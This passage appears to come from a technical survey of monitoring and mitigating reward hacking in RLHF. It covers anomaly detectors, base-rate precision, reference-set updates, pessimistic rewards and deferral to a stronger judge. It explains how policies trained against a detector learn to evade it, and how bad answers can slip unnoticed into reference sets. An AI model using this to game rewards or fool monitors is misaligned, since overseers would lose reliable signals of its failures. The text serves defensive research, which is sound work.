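The reported averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, so they overstate how well all the monitors catch unfamiliar failures. Without those conversations, adding both detectors raises recall from 31.3% to 39.2%, which is a slightly larger improvement than in the reported averages but a lower final recall.

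The detectors clearly helped with jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy, but made almost no difference for insecure code and the two kinds of deception about tools. The ensemble's score was the highest of its five members' scores, so a high score from one member could have raised it, but the members' outputs were too similar for this to help.

Feng and colleagues also prompted instruction-tuned models to rate, from 0 to 100, how well a conversation followed a set of principles. With Gemma 2 9B, the average detection rate was only 18.2%, because the model occasionally gave safe conversations very bad ratings, which forced the threshold to be strict. The other five base models caught nothing. Coarse ratings may partly explain this, as with the phishing scores.

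The detectors help much less when the developer accepts fewer false alarms. At a false positive rate of 2%, adding the Mahalanobis detector raised the reported average from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 0.5%, the same addition raised the average only from 33.7% to 34.9%, and adding both detectors raised it to 35.5%.

### Why each detector misses what it misses

The perplexity detector averages over the whole conversation, so it works best when many tokens are surprising. Flattery runs through most sentences of a sycophantic reply, whereas an assistant's lie about a failed function call takes only a few words in an otherwise normal conversation.

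Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens with an average −log *p* of 1, which gives a perplexity of 2.7. If flattery raises −log *p* to 2 for half of the tokens, the perplexity rises to 4.5. If a lie instead raises −log *p* to 8 for five tokens, the perplexity rises only to 3.2, although those five tokens are far more surprising. Scoring the conversation by its most surprising passage instead of the average might catch the lie, but it would probably also flag every rare name.

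For the Mahalanobis detector, Feng and colleagues plotted the features of a 32-billion-parameter classifier along their two main directions of variation. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay along the same line, so their features were fairly normal. Insecure code and the tool conversations lay further away, and the detector improved most over the classifier alone in these cases.

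This explanation is less convincing when the gains are measured in absolute terms. With this classifier, recall on insecure code rose only from zero to 3.2%, an infinite relative improvement but a smaller gain than the 6.5 percentage points on sycophancy or the 22 on jailbreaks. So the plot may show where the classifier fails more than where the detector succeeds.

Feng and colleagues attribute the overlap with familiar conversations to feature collapse in the classifier. The pretrained model's features should preserve more information, but using them gave worse results. The reported average was 38.8% with no detector, between 39.3% and 40.0% with the pretrained model's features, and 44.8% with the fine-tuned classifier's features. The 44.8% result also depended on taking the features at the last token, as averaging them over all tokens gave only 39.3%.

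### Larger models and more varied training data

With Qwen2.5 models, the reported average for the classifier alone rose from 29.3% at 1.5 billion parameters to 32.0% at 7 billion and 36.0% at 32 billion. The smallest classifier with both detectors reached 36.7%, slightly more than the largest classifier alone, which is about 20 times its size. It also scored higher on just the seven held-out failures (29.9% against 28.5%). If this is typical, improving recall by adding detectors takes much less compute than training a larger classifier.

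The trend is less clear with Gemma 2. When the model grew from 9 to 27 billion parameters, the classifier alone improved slightly, from 38.8% to 40.4%, but the version with both detectors fell from 45.7% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit the largest model. Either way, it is too early to assume that the detectors will help much larger models to the same extent.

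Developers could also train the classifier on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the seven held-out sets to the original training data and measuring recall on the remaining one, repeating this for each set. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall was 51.8%, more than the detectors achieved. Recall on scheming more than doubled, to 81.6%, and recall on hidden tool use rose from 2.8% to 40.7%, but recall on insecure code stayed at 1.9%.

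Part of this improvement comes from similarities between the sets, since a classifier trained on one kind of deception about tools will recognise the other more easily. To separate this from the benefit of variety, Feng and colleagues also trained six classifiers, each on the original data plus one extra set, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. The single classifier trained on all six sets did much better than this group on scheming and hidden tool use, but about the same or worse on most of the other kinds of failure. They conclude that variety doesn't reliably improve recall on new failures.

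That may be too pessimistic. Each of the six classifiers was allowed to flag 1% of safe conversations, so the group could flag up to 6%, while the single classifier flagged 1%. Still, nobody can include every future failure in the training data, and these results don't show how much a detector would add to a classifier with more varied training.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless text, MOOD includes 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. It flagged 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added, 10.9% with perplexity added instead, and 97.8% with both. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised recall on insecure code to only 1.8%, so in this feature space a harmless change of language stood out far more than insecure code did.

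Feng and colleagues then added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set. The false positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%.

Adding just 20 examples can matter even in a large reference set. Suppose 10,000 reference answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and Swahili text lies at 100, so its distance from the mean is 100 standard deviations. Adding 20 examples at 100 hardly moves the mean, but it raises the standard deviation to about 4.6, and the distance drops to 22. The same calculation applies to 20 examples of a reward hack.

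Swahili is the only harmless unfamiliar set in the benchmark. A flag on insecure code, for example, may only mean that code is unusual in the training data, so it would be useful to know how often the detectors also flag secure code.

### Base rates

When failures are rare, most alarms are false even with a 1% false positive rate on familiar text. Suppose a policy writes one million responses and one in a thousand is bad. With a recall of 45.7% and a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor flags 457 of the 1,000 bad responses and 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones. So 4.4% of its flags are correct, compared with 3.7% for the classifier alone.

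The general formula for the share of flags that are right, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}$$

where π is the share of responses that are bad, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate. To make half the flags right in this example, the developer would have to reduce *F* to about 0.046% without losing any recall. A conformal threshold that strict needs nearly 2,200 reference cases before it can flag anything, slightly more than the 2,160 familiar safe conversations in MOOD's test set.

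Unfamiliar but harmless responses add to the false alarms. If 1% of the good responses were as unfamiliar to the monitor as the Swahili conversations, it would raise about 9,700 more false alarms, nearly doubling the total.

Abbasi and colleagues measured how the precision of detectors for hijacked agents depends on how rare hijacking is. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its flags would be correct if 2% of sessions were hijacked, and only 0.4% if 0.1% were. Precision also varied with the normal sessions included. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% with ordinary sessions and 3.9% with harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, assumed that 8% of cases were bad and set a deliberately lenient standard. A monitor had to catch at least three quarters of the bad cases,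 and at least 70% of its flags had to be correct. None of the models met this standard.

Once a policy discovers a hack that earns high reward, though, reinforcement learning makes that hack more common. If 20% of responses were bad, 92% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. This kind of detector is therefore much better at confirming that a hack has spread than at finding the first few examples.

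A developer can also use the overall share of flagged responses, even when most individual flags are wrong. In the example with a million responses, the monitor flags 1.045% of them. If she knows *R* and *F*, she can estimate the share that is bad:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - F}{R - F} = \frac{0.01045 - 0.01}{0.457 - 0.01} \approx 0.001$$

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses this correction for content moderation and warns that, when violations are rare, the false positive rate matters much more than recall. If the true *F* were 0.95% instead of 1%, the correct answer here would roughly double. A small rise in the flagged share is therefore hard to interpret, but a large one, like the late jump in InfoRM's outlier proportion, is informative.

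A developer can try to limit the share of flags that are false instead of fixing the false positive rate. If the developer will tolerate a share *q* of false flags in a batch of *m* responses, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the responses' p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, and flags the first *k* responses. Bates and colleagues proved that, with conformal p-values, this keeps the share of false flags at or below *q* on average, even though all the p-values depend on the same reference set.

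Suppose there are 10,000 responses, 999 reference answers, and *q* is 20%. The lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure can't flag responses with that p-value unless at least 50 of them score above every reference answer. About ten of 10,000 familiar responses would do so by luck, which is 20% of 50. The 20% limit applies to the average share of false flags over many batches. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops bounds for a particular batch.

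However, a flag counts as false here only if the response is familiar, so the Swahili conversations would all count as correct detections. The procedure can therefore keep the share of familiar responses among the flags low even if most flagged responses are harmless.

### Updating the reference set

As a policy learns, its harmless answers also change, so a detector with a fixed reference set will raise more and more false alarms. The developer then has to decide which new answers to treat as familiar.

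She also needs a new threshold whenever she retrains the reward model, because retraining changes its features and old distances are no longer comparable with new ones. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new model, then scoring a fresh set of confirmed normal cases before putting the alarm into use. They suggest using at least 1,000 cases.

Frequent recalibration increases the risk of setting a threshold that is too lenient. If each new threshold has an independent 5% chance of being too lenient, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will be. Allowing each only a 0.25% chance keeps the total risk below 5%, but requires more reference cases. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) uses a similar limit on total risk to maintain one false alarm guarantee while a developer repeatedly changes the model, score or threshold of a question-answering system. *WATCH* (2025) instead adapts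 automatically to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when a change is harmful or too extreme.

Automatic adaptation is risky when the policy itself causes the change. The word-count detector from the beginning has a reference average of 200 words and a standard deviation of 60. Suppose the average answer grows by 10 words in each round of training, and the developer replaces the reference set with the latest answers after each round. Each new average is only 0.17 standard deviations above the reference average, so the detector raises no alarm. After 50 rounds the average answer has 700 words, 8.3 standard deviations above the original average.

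Resetting the threshold without labels has a similar weakness. When Abbasi and colleagues moved their detectors to a new domain, they used 200 unlabelled sessions to choose thresholds that restored the original share of sessions flagged. This reduced one detector's false positive rate to between 22% and 31%, which is still high. Another detector's recall fell to between 12% and 27% in an analysis where 2% of sessions were hijacked.

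Bad answers can also enter the reference set unnoticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that this usually makes a detector miss more anomalies without raising more false alarms. Suppose a detector always scores bad answers above good ones, and 50 of the 999 reference answers are bad. At a 1% threshold, a new answer triggers the alarm only if at most nine reference answers score at least as high. A new bad answer must therefore rank in the top ten of 51 bad answers, including itself, so recall falls from 100% to about 20%. A good answer can't trigger the alarm, because all 50 bad reference answers score higher.

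The measured effect was smaller but still considerable. In six image tests with a target false positive rate of 1% and a reference set containing 5% outliers, the actual rate fell to 0.4%, and the detector would have caught almost twice as many outliers with a clean reference set. Removing the highest-scoring 5% without checking them also removed unusual normal images and raised the false positive rate to 3.6%. When Bashari and colleagues simulated a person checking the 50 highest-scoring images and removed only the confirmed outliers, they recovered about four fifths of the lost detections and kept the false positive rate at 0.8%. With only 50 randomly chosen, checked images as the reference set, the detector caught nothing, because the lowest possible p-value was about 0.02, above the 1% target.

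This remedy assumes that the outliers have high anomaly scores. A policy that has learned to exploit familiar-looking answers, or that loses reward for high anomaly scores, will produce bad answers with low anomaly scores. A person who checks only the answers with the highest anomaly scores won't find them. The developer should therefore also check a random sample before adding new answers to the reference set. The developer should also keep running a detector with the original reference set alongside the updated one, so that slow changes remain visible.

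## Lowering the reward for unfamiliar behaviour during training

People can't review every flag in a training run that produces millions of answers, so a developer needs an automatic way to handle them. The simplest is pessimism, which lowers the reward for uncertain or unfamiliar answers. InfoRM does this with a distance penalty, and Coste and colleagues deduct reward when several reward models disagree about an answer.

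### How much to subtract

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual rules for combining an ensemble's scores are versions of one formula. Suppose *K* models give an answer the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$. The plain mean gives each score a weight of 1/*K*. To be pessimistic, we can ask how low the average could fall if some models deserved more weight than others. With no limit on the weights, the worst case would put everything on the lowest score, so the formula charges for any departure from equal weights:

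$$\tilde r = \min_q \left\{ \sum_k q_k r_k + b \sum_k q_k \log(K q_k) \right\}$$

The new weights $q_k$ add up to 1. The second sum is the KL divergence between them and equal weights, and *b* is the penalty per unit of divergence. When *b* is small, the worst case can be far from the plain mean.

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero, while keeping their sum at 1, makes $q_k$ proportional to $e^{-r_k/b}$. Lower scores therefore get more weight. If *C* is the average of $e^{-r_k/b}$ over the models, then log(*K*$q_k$) equals −$r_k$/*b* − log *C*. When we substitute this into the second sum, the terms containing the scores cancel, which leaves −*b* log *C*, or

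$$\tilde r = -b \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/b}\right]$$

As *b* grows, moving the weights becomes too expensive, and the formula approaches the mean. As *b* approaches zero, the exponential for the lowest score dwarfs the others, and the formula approaches the minimum. In between, we can expand it as

$$\tilde r = \text{mean} - \frac{\text{variance}}{2b} + \dots$$

where the remaining terms depend on how skewed and heavy-tailed the scores are. They vanish if the scores follow a bell curve. Cutting the series off after the variance gives the deduction that Coste and colleagues used, except that they tuned its size by hand.

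If eight of ten models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2, the mean score is 1.2 and the minimum is −2.

| | *b* = 10 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 1.06 | −0.46 | −1.60 |
| Mean minus variance/2*b* | 1.06 | −0.22 | −4.49 |

At *b* = 1, the worst case puts 93% of the weight on the two dissenting models, and the variance rule's penalty is slightly too small. At *b* = 0.25, the penalty is far too large and gives a reward lower than any reweighting of these ten scores could produce. The scores form two separate clusters, which look nothing like a bell curve, and a disputed answer may well get scores like these.

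Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate anything more detailed. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. A developer could prevent results like −4.49 by keeping the reward at or above the lowest score in the ensemble.

They also suggest, mainly for simplicity, setting *b* equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Loosening that penalty then automatically increases the pessimism. If both are 1, ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\tilde r}$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, the multiplier is 3.3 with the mean score and 0.63 with the pessimistic one.

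Uncertainty about a reward doesn't by itself require lowering it. The same paper uses a Bayesian argument to derive a mirror-image formula, *b* log E[exp(*r*/*b*)], which gives 1.78 in the example at *b* = 1, above the mean. The reason to use the lower value is that optimisation favours answers that the reward model scores too high. The paper is purely theoretical, and its formula can't correct for errors that all the models share.

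### Trusting uncertain scores less

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the same amount from every score in the group therefore leaves the advantages unchanged. Pessimism about uncertain scores can steer the policy away from a single unfamiliar answer, but it has no effect when an unfamiliar prompt makes all the scores equally uncertain.

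Pan and colleagues, whose reward model predicts a range of likely rewards, give an example of four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A long answer full of buzzwords scores 20, a good short one scores 8, and the mean of all four is 9. The long answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the short one gets −0.15, so training reinforces the bad answer and discourages the good one.

Their remedy is to shrink the advantages of answers with wide ranges. It converts the width of each range into a noise variance $n_i$ and subtracts the average noise from the variance of the group's scores to estimate the real variation, $s^2$. The new advantage is

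$$\tilde A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n_i} \cdot \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{s}$$

In their example, the group's variance is about 44. If the long answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each, $s^2$ is about 18 and the long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. However, the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the long answer's score still inflates the mean. Shrinking an advantage also differs from pessimism, because the policy learns little from the uncertain answer in either direction, whereas a deduction discourages that answer.

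The paper's abstract mentions less reward hacking, but its experiments test only how well the model predicts ratings, and the paper leaves policy training to future work. In those experiments, scores with narrow ranges were more reliable. For the half of the test answers with the narrowest ranges, the model's predictions explained 54%, 79% and 98.5% of the variation in ratings on three datasets, compared with 36%, 56% and 85% for a model without uncertainty estimates on randomly chosen halves.

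*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also discounts rewards for uncertainty about people's preferences, as Lou and colleagues do. This extra discount is harder to justify, since the reward model can correctly predict that people are evenly split.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did train policies. They argue that the sign of the advantage matters most, since it decides whether training encourages or discourages an answer. Their method calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would reverse the sign:

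$$\Delta_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert}$$

The advantage $A_i$ is the answer's score minus the group's mean score, $h_i$ is the answer's feature vector, and $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. The sign of an answer's advantage is fragile if the answer scores close to the mean but has very different features from the rest of the group. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/$\Delta_i$, using a new ε for each batch.

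In the example with the brief tip, the advantages before dividing by the standard deviation are 11 for the long answer and −1 for the good one. Suppose the long answer's features lie 60 units from the group's average, the good answer's lie 20 units away, and ε is 0.1. The advantages become 5 and +1, so training now encourages the good answer. With other numbers the method could reverse a correct sign, so only experiments can show whether it helps. Experiments on summarisation and instruction-following tasks compared it with other methods, including an ensemble with a variance deduction and the token-level method described next. It achieved the best win rate in most settings, as judged by a gold reward model, and it needs neither several reward models nor the original comparison data.

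### Penalising unfamiliar tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, look for the point at which an answer becomes unfamiliar. Their reward model has a second output, which learns to predict the next token in the answers it was trained to score. If this output gives the policy's next token zero probability, the token is "unsupported", and training treats it as leading to the lowest possible total reward. (A neural network's predicted probabilities are never exactly zero, so in practice the rule needs a cut-off.)

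Suppose a 200-token answer becomes unfamiliar at token 150. Deducting from the final reward would also penalise the 149 ordinary tokens before it. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), a method from Dai and colleagues, penalises the unfamiliar, or "unsupported", token directly. Earlier tokens lose value only to the extent that they make an unsupported token likely. Dai and colleagues prove that once the policy uses only supported tokens, the penalty no longer distorts the values of those tokens.

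To test BSPO, the researchers trained a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters and had it label 30,000 examples. Three smaller reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, learned from these labels, then served as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy. With BSPO, the gold score rose throughout training and ended highest at all three reward model sizes. Most of the alternatives showed overoptimisation. These included a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models that used either the lowest score or a deduction for variance.

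The experiment also provides evidence on whether errors cluster in unfamiliar regions. Dai and colleagues collected the answers that policies wrote during training and paired each with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt. The small reward model ranked 75.9% of pairs the same way as the gold one when the answers contained only supported tokens, but 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. Timing may explain some of the difference, because unsupported tokens became more common late in training, when the policy had also had longer to exploit other kinds of errors.

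BSPO can't help with errors on familiar answers, such as a padded induction proof in which every word is a likely continuation of the words before it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reward model is accurate on familiar data, and that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answers.

### Penalising departures from a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reuses the traffic and COVID simulations from the Polynomaly benchmark. It takes distance from a trusted policy, which Polynomaly used as an alarm, and makes it part of the reward.

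They assume that the flawed reward has a correlation of *ρ* with the true one in the situations the trusted policy encounters, and they allow the two to differ by any amount elsewhere. If *G* is the new policy's gain in flawed reward over the trusted policy, and both gains are in standard deviations, they prove that

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{p^2}{q} - 1$$

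The sum runs over every combination of situation and action. For each combination, *p* is how often the new policy produces it and *q* is how often the trusted policy does. The new policy must not produce any combination that the trusted policy never produces.

If the trusted policy has a car parked on the ramp 1% of the time and the new policy has one there 50% of the time, χ² is about 24. With a correlation of 0.8, the flawed reward must then rise by about 3 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any real improvement. If the trusted policy parked there only 0.01% of the time, χ² would be about 2,500, while the KL divergence would rise only from 1.6 to 3.9. A χ² penalty is therefore much harsher than a KL penalty on behaviour that was previously very rare.

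The penalty compares the states the policies reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, if a policy gives slightly less insulin at each step, each action looks almost normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions.

Calculating *p* and *q* directly is impractical, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Its output estimates the ratio *p*/*q*, and the reward falls as the ratio rises. They alternate between training the discriminator and training the policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for the best version of each penalty.

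| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations reached | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | (equivalent) | – |

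Without a penalty, reward hacking made every policy worse than the trusted one. With a penalty for reaching different situations from the trusted policy, the trained policies outperformed it in all four simulations. Only the chatbot used a learned reward, and its gain was small. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have, so the results show what the method can achieve with ideal tuning.

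### Whether a penalty on novelty blocks improvements

A new policy has to behave differently from the old one to be better, so any penalty on unfamiliar behaviour also discourages some improvements. In the COVID simulation, training on the true reward improved on the trusted policy by 9.6 points, while the best penalised policy gained only 2.0, about a fifth as much. In the traffic and glucose simulations, the penalised policies achieved about 85% of the possible gain. The amount of improvement lost therefore depends on how far the best behaviour is from the trusted behaviour, which a developer usually doesn't know in advance.

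A penalty on behaviour unfamiliar to the reward model should restrict useful learning less than one that holds the policy near its starting point. BSPO avoided overoptimisation at KL divergences where an ordinary KL penalty did not. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic, and policies trained on its scores did better without a KL penalty than with one. In image generation, *GARDO* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but uses uncertainty to decide how much of it to apply, so that reliable samples are not penalised unnecessarily.

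Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, make a similar argument about best-of-*n* selection. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy. The network's prediction error serves as the anomaly score, and they subtract a multiple of it from the reward. On school maths problems, when answers were selected by reward alone, accuracy rose to 79.3% as *n* increased, then fell to 71.5% at *n* = 512. With the error subtracted, accuracy at *n* = 512 was 81.1%.

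But the anomaly score alone, with no reward at all, reached 80.3%. On two other sets of problems, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining the two:

| Accuracy at *n* = 512 | Reward model | Anomaly score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Harder maths | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

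Much of the benefit apparently came from typical answers being right more often, as in a majority vote. That benefit would not carry over to tasks where the best answer is unusual.

The most direct reply to the objection is to penalise only novelty that looks harmful. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try anything out. Its method, DOSER, adds noise to an action and uses a generative model to remove it. The model learned from the recorded actions, so it reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, and the size of the error is the anomaly score. A second model predicts the situation each unfamiliar action would lead to. The action earns a bonus if that situation is familiar and at least as valuable as the one the best familiar action would lead to. Otherwise, it receives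 a penalty.

On nine simulated walking and running tasks, where 100 is roughly expert level, penalising all unfamiliar actions gave an average score of 91.6. Penalising only the harmful ones raised the average to 92.1 but lowered the score on three tasks. Adding the bonus raised the average to 93.2. These gains are small, and the simple penalty was already competitive with earlier methods.

DOSER's test would be hard to apply to text. A robot can make an unfamiliar movement and return to a familiar position, but an unfamiliar passage stays in the answer and makes everything after it unfamiliar too. DOSER also evaluates outcomes using values learned from recorded rewards, which it treats as correct. With a learned reward model, those values would come from scores that may be wrong. In the earlier mathematics example, the valid proof by drawing and the irrelevant code both score highly, so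 a selective penalty would need other information to penalise the code but not the proof.

A developer can also make pessimism less severe by ruling out implausible worst cases. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy for the worst true reward that still has a given correlation with the flawed reward. One version allows only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration in a traffic simulation. This version did best when the worst case used those features, but its performance declined when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

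### What happens to the detector

A policy trained against a detector learns to get low anomaly scores from it, so those scores are no longer independent evidence. This applies to InfoRM's distance penalty, the ensemble deduction and BSPO. Dai and colleagues report that unsupported tokens stayed rare during BSPO training, but only the gold score shows that the answers improved.

One response is to keep a separate detector out of training, as Miao and colleagues did when they used InfoRM's outliers only to decide when to stop. The separate detector should use different features and different data from the one in the reward, or a policy that learns to avoid triggering one may also avoid triggering the other. A developer who trains 20 policies and keeps the one that triggers the fewest alarms is still selecting for low anomaly scores, much as best-of-*n* selects for high rewards. The more often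 she uses the detector to make such choices, the less she can infer from an absence of alarms. It is unclear how independent a separate detector remains over a long project.

Another response is to update the detector regularly. Laidlaw and colleagues keep training their discriminator on the policy's latest behaviour, so it should soon penalise a new departure from the trusted policy. Liu and colleagues found that the original version trained the discriminator too little, so its estimates were poor and policies still reached situations that the trusted policy never did. Training it more at each step made these situations considerably less common and improved the policies' worst-case rewards. In the COVID and glucose simulations, the discriminator detected no such situations for any policy, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed them.

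Retraining a discriminator needs no human labels, because the trusted behaviour stays the same. Moving the reference is riskier. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that periodically resetting the reference policy in the KL penalty led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate. But each reset makes whatever the policy has learned so far part of the reference, including any hacks, much as the word-count detector accepted ever longer answers when its reference set kept moving. Fresh human labels, as in the Atari experiments, avoid this problem because they also correct the reward model's errors.

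## Passing flagged cases to a stronger judge or a person

Because fresh human labels cost too much to collect for every answer, a developer can let the reward model score familiar answers and send only the flagged ones to a slower, more reliable source, such as a large judge model or a person. Researchers call this deferral. Unlike pessimism, deferral doesn't penalise a good answer for being unfamiliar. In the earlier mathematics example, a competent judge would confirm that the proof by drawing deserves its high score and would reject the irrelevant code.

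Deferral also works for actions. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model chooses an agent's actions, and a larger one chooses instead whenever the small model's token probabilities show too much uncertainty.

### A router with a Gaussian process layer

Xu and colleagues built a router of this kind for policy training. It starts with a preference model, which compares two answers directly and so has no arbitrary constant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human comparisons to make this model, showing it each pair in both orders so that position would not matter.

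An ordinary preference model ends with a weighted sum of its features *h*. This one first passes *h* through *D* cosine waves with random frequencies *W* and offsets *b*, which stay fixed during training:

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh + b), \qquad g = \theta \cdot \phi(h)$$

Here θ denotes the learned weights and *g* the predicted preference. The cosines are useful because the product φ(*h*) · φ(*h*′) is close to $e^{-\lVert h - h' \rVert^2/2}$. This exponential is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1, and 0.01 at a distance of 3. A training comparison therefore has almost no influence on predictions for pairs far from it. A layer like this approximates a Gaussian process.

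After training, Xu and colleagues froze the model and went through the training pairs once more to calculate the uncertainty *u*:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma\, \phi}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\, \phi_i \phi_i^{\top}$$

The model's predicted probability for training pair *i* is $p_i$, and λ and τ are constants. This is the Bayesian linear head's calculation with the weights of up to 0.25 left in, except that φ always has a length of about 1. So *u* rises when φ points in a direction that few training pairs cover, not when the features are large.

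Suppose λ is 10 and, for simplicity, τ is 1. The training set contains 100 pairs with identical features, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. For a new pair with the same features, *u* is √(1 + 10/26), or 1.18. For a pair unrelated to them, *u* is √11, or 3.3. The model divides the preference *g* by *u*, so a *g* of 2 becomes 1.7 for the familiar pair and 0.6 for the unrelated one, giving probabilities of 0.85 and 0.65.

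The method, whose full name is spectral-normalised Gaussian process, also uses spectral normalisation. This limits how much a layer can stretch the distances between its inputs, so that distances between features stay meaningful. Xu and colleagues applied it only in the last block of the network, so it probably offers little protection against feature collapse in the earlier blocks.

The router keeps the preference model's prediction if *u* is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, it sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, which judges that the first response is better, the second is better, or they are tied. The router converts these verdicts to preferences of 2, −2 and 0, respectively.

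A single call to the judge can determine whether policy training encourages or discourages an answer. During training, the policy writes four answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its average lead over the other three. If the preference model puts these leads at 0.6, 0.3 and 1.5, the advantage is 0.8, and training encourages the answer. If the third comparison is uncertain and the judge reverses it, the leads become 0.6, 0.3 and −2, and the advantage falls to −0.37, so training discourages the answer.

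### Why only epistemic uncertainty triggers a call

When *g* is close to zero, the preference model rates two answers about equally. This is the right prediction for two jokes that split annotators 50 to 50, and a stronger judge could only confirm it. When *u* is high, few training comparisons resembled the pair, so a judge that generalises better may well score it more accurately. Xu and colleagues therefore use only *u* to decide which pairs to send to the stronger judge.

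The two cases are harder to separate in practice. The preference model may also put *g* near zero because it can't find the error in one of two long, familiar-looking proofs. A reasoning model might find it, but the router won't send it the pair. Xu and colleagues compared their rule only with random routing, so we don't know whether *u* selects better cases to route than a small *g* would.

### Results on reward benchmarks

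The preference model was less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty, both on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark of 11,943 comparisons designed to expose a preference for style over content. The correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with thousands of pairs even a weak correlation would be statistically significant. Uncertainty was also higher on both benchmarks than on comparisons from the training dataset.

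In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues sent the most uncertain pairs to the judge, then repeated the test with the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
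| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs gave 86% of the improvement from sending all of them. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% gave 69%.

Counting calls to the judge slightly overstates the router's advantage, because the judge takes longer on uncertain pairs. But the router is still more accurate than random selection for the same running time. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

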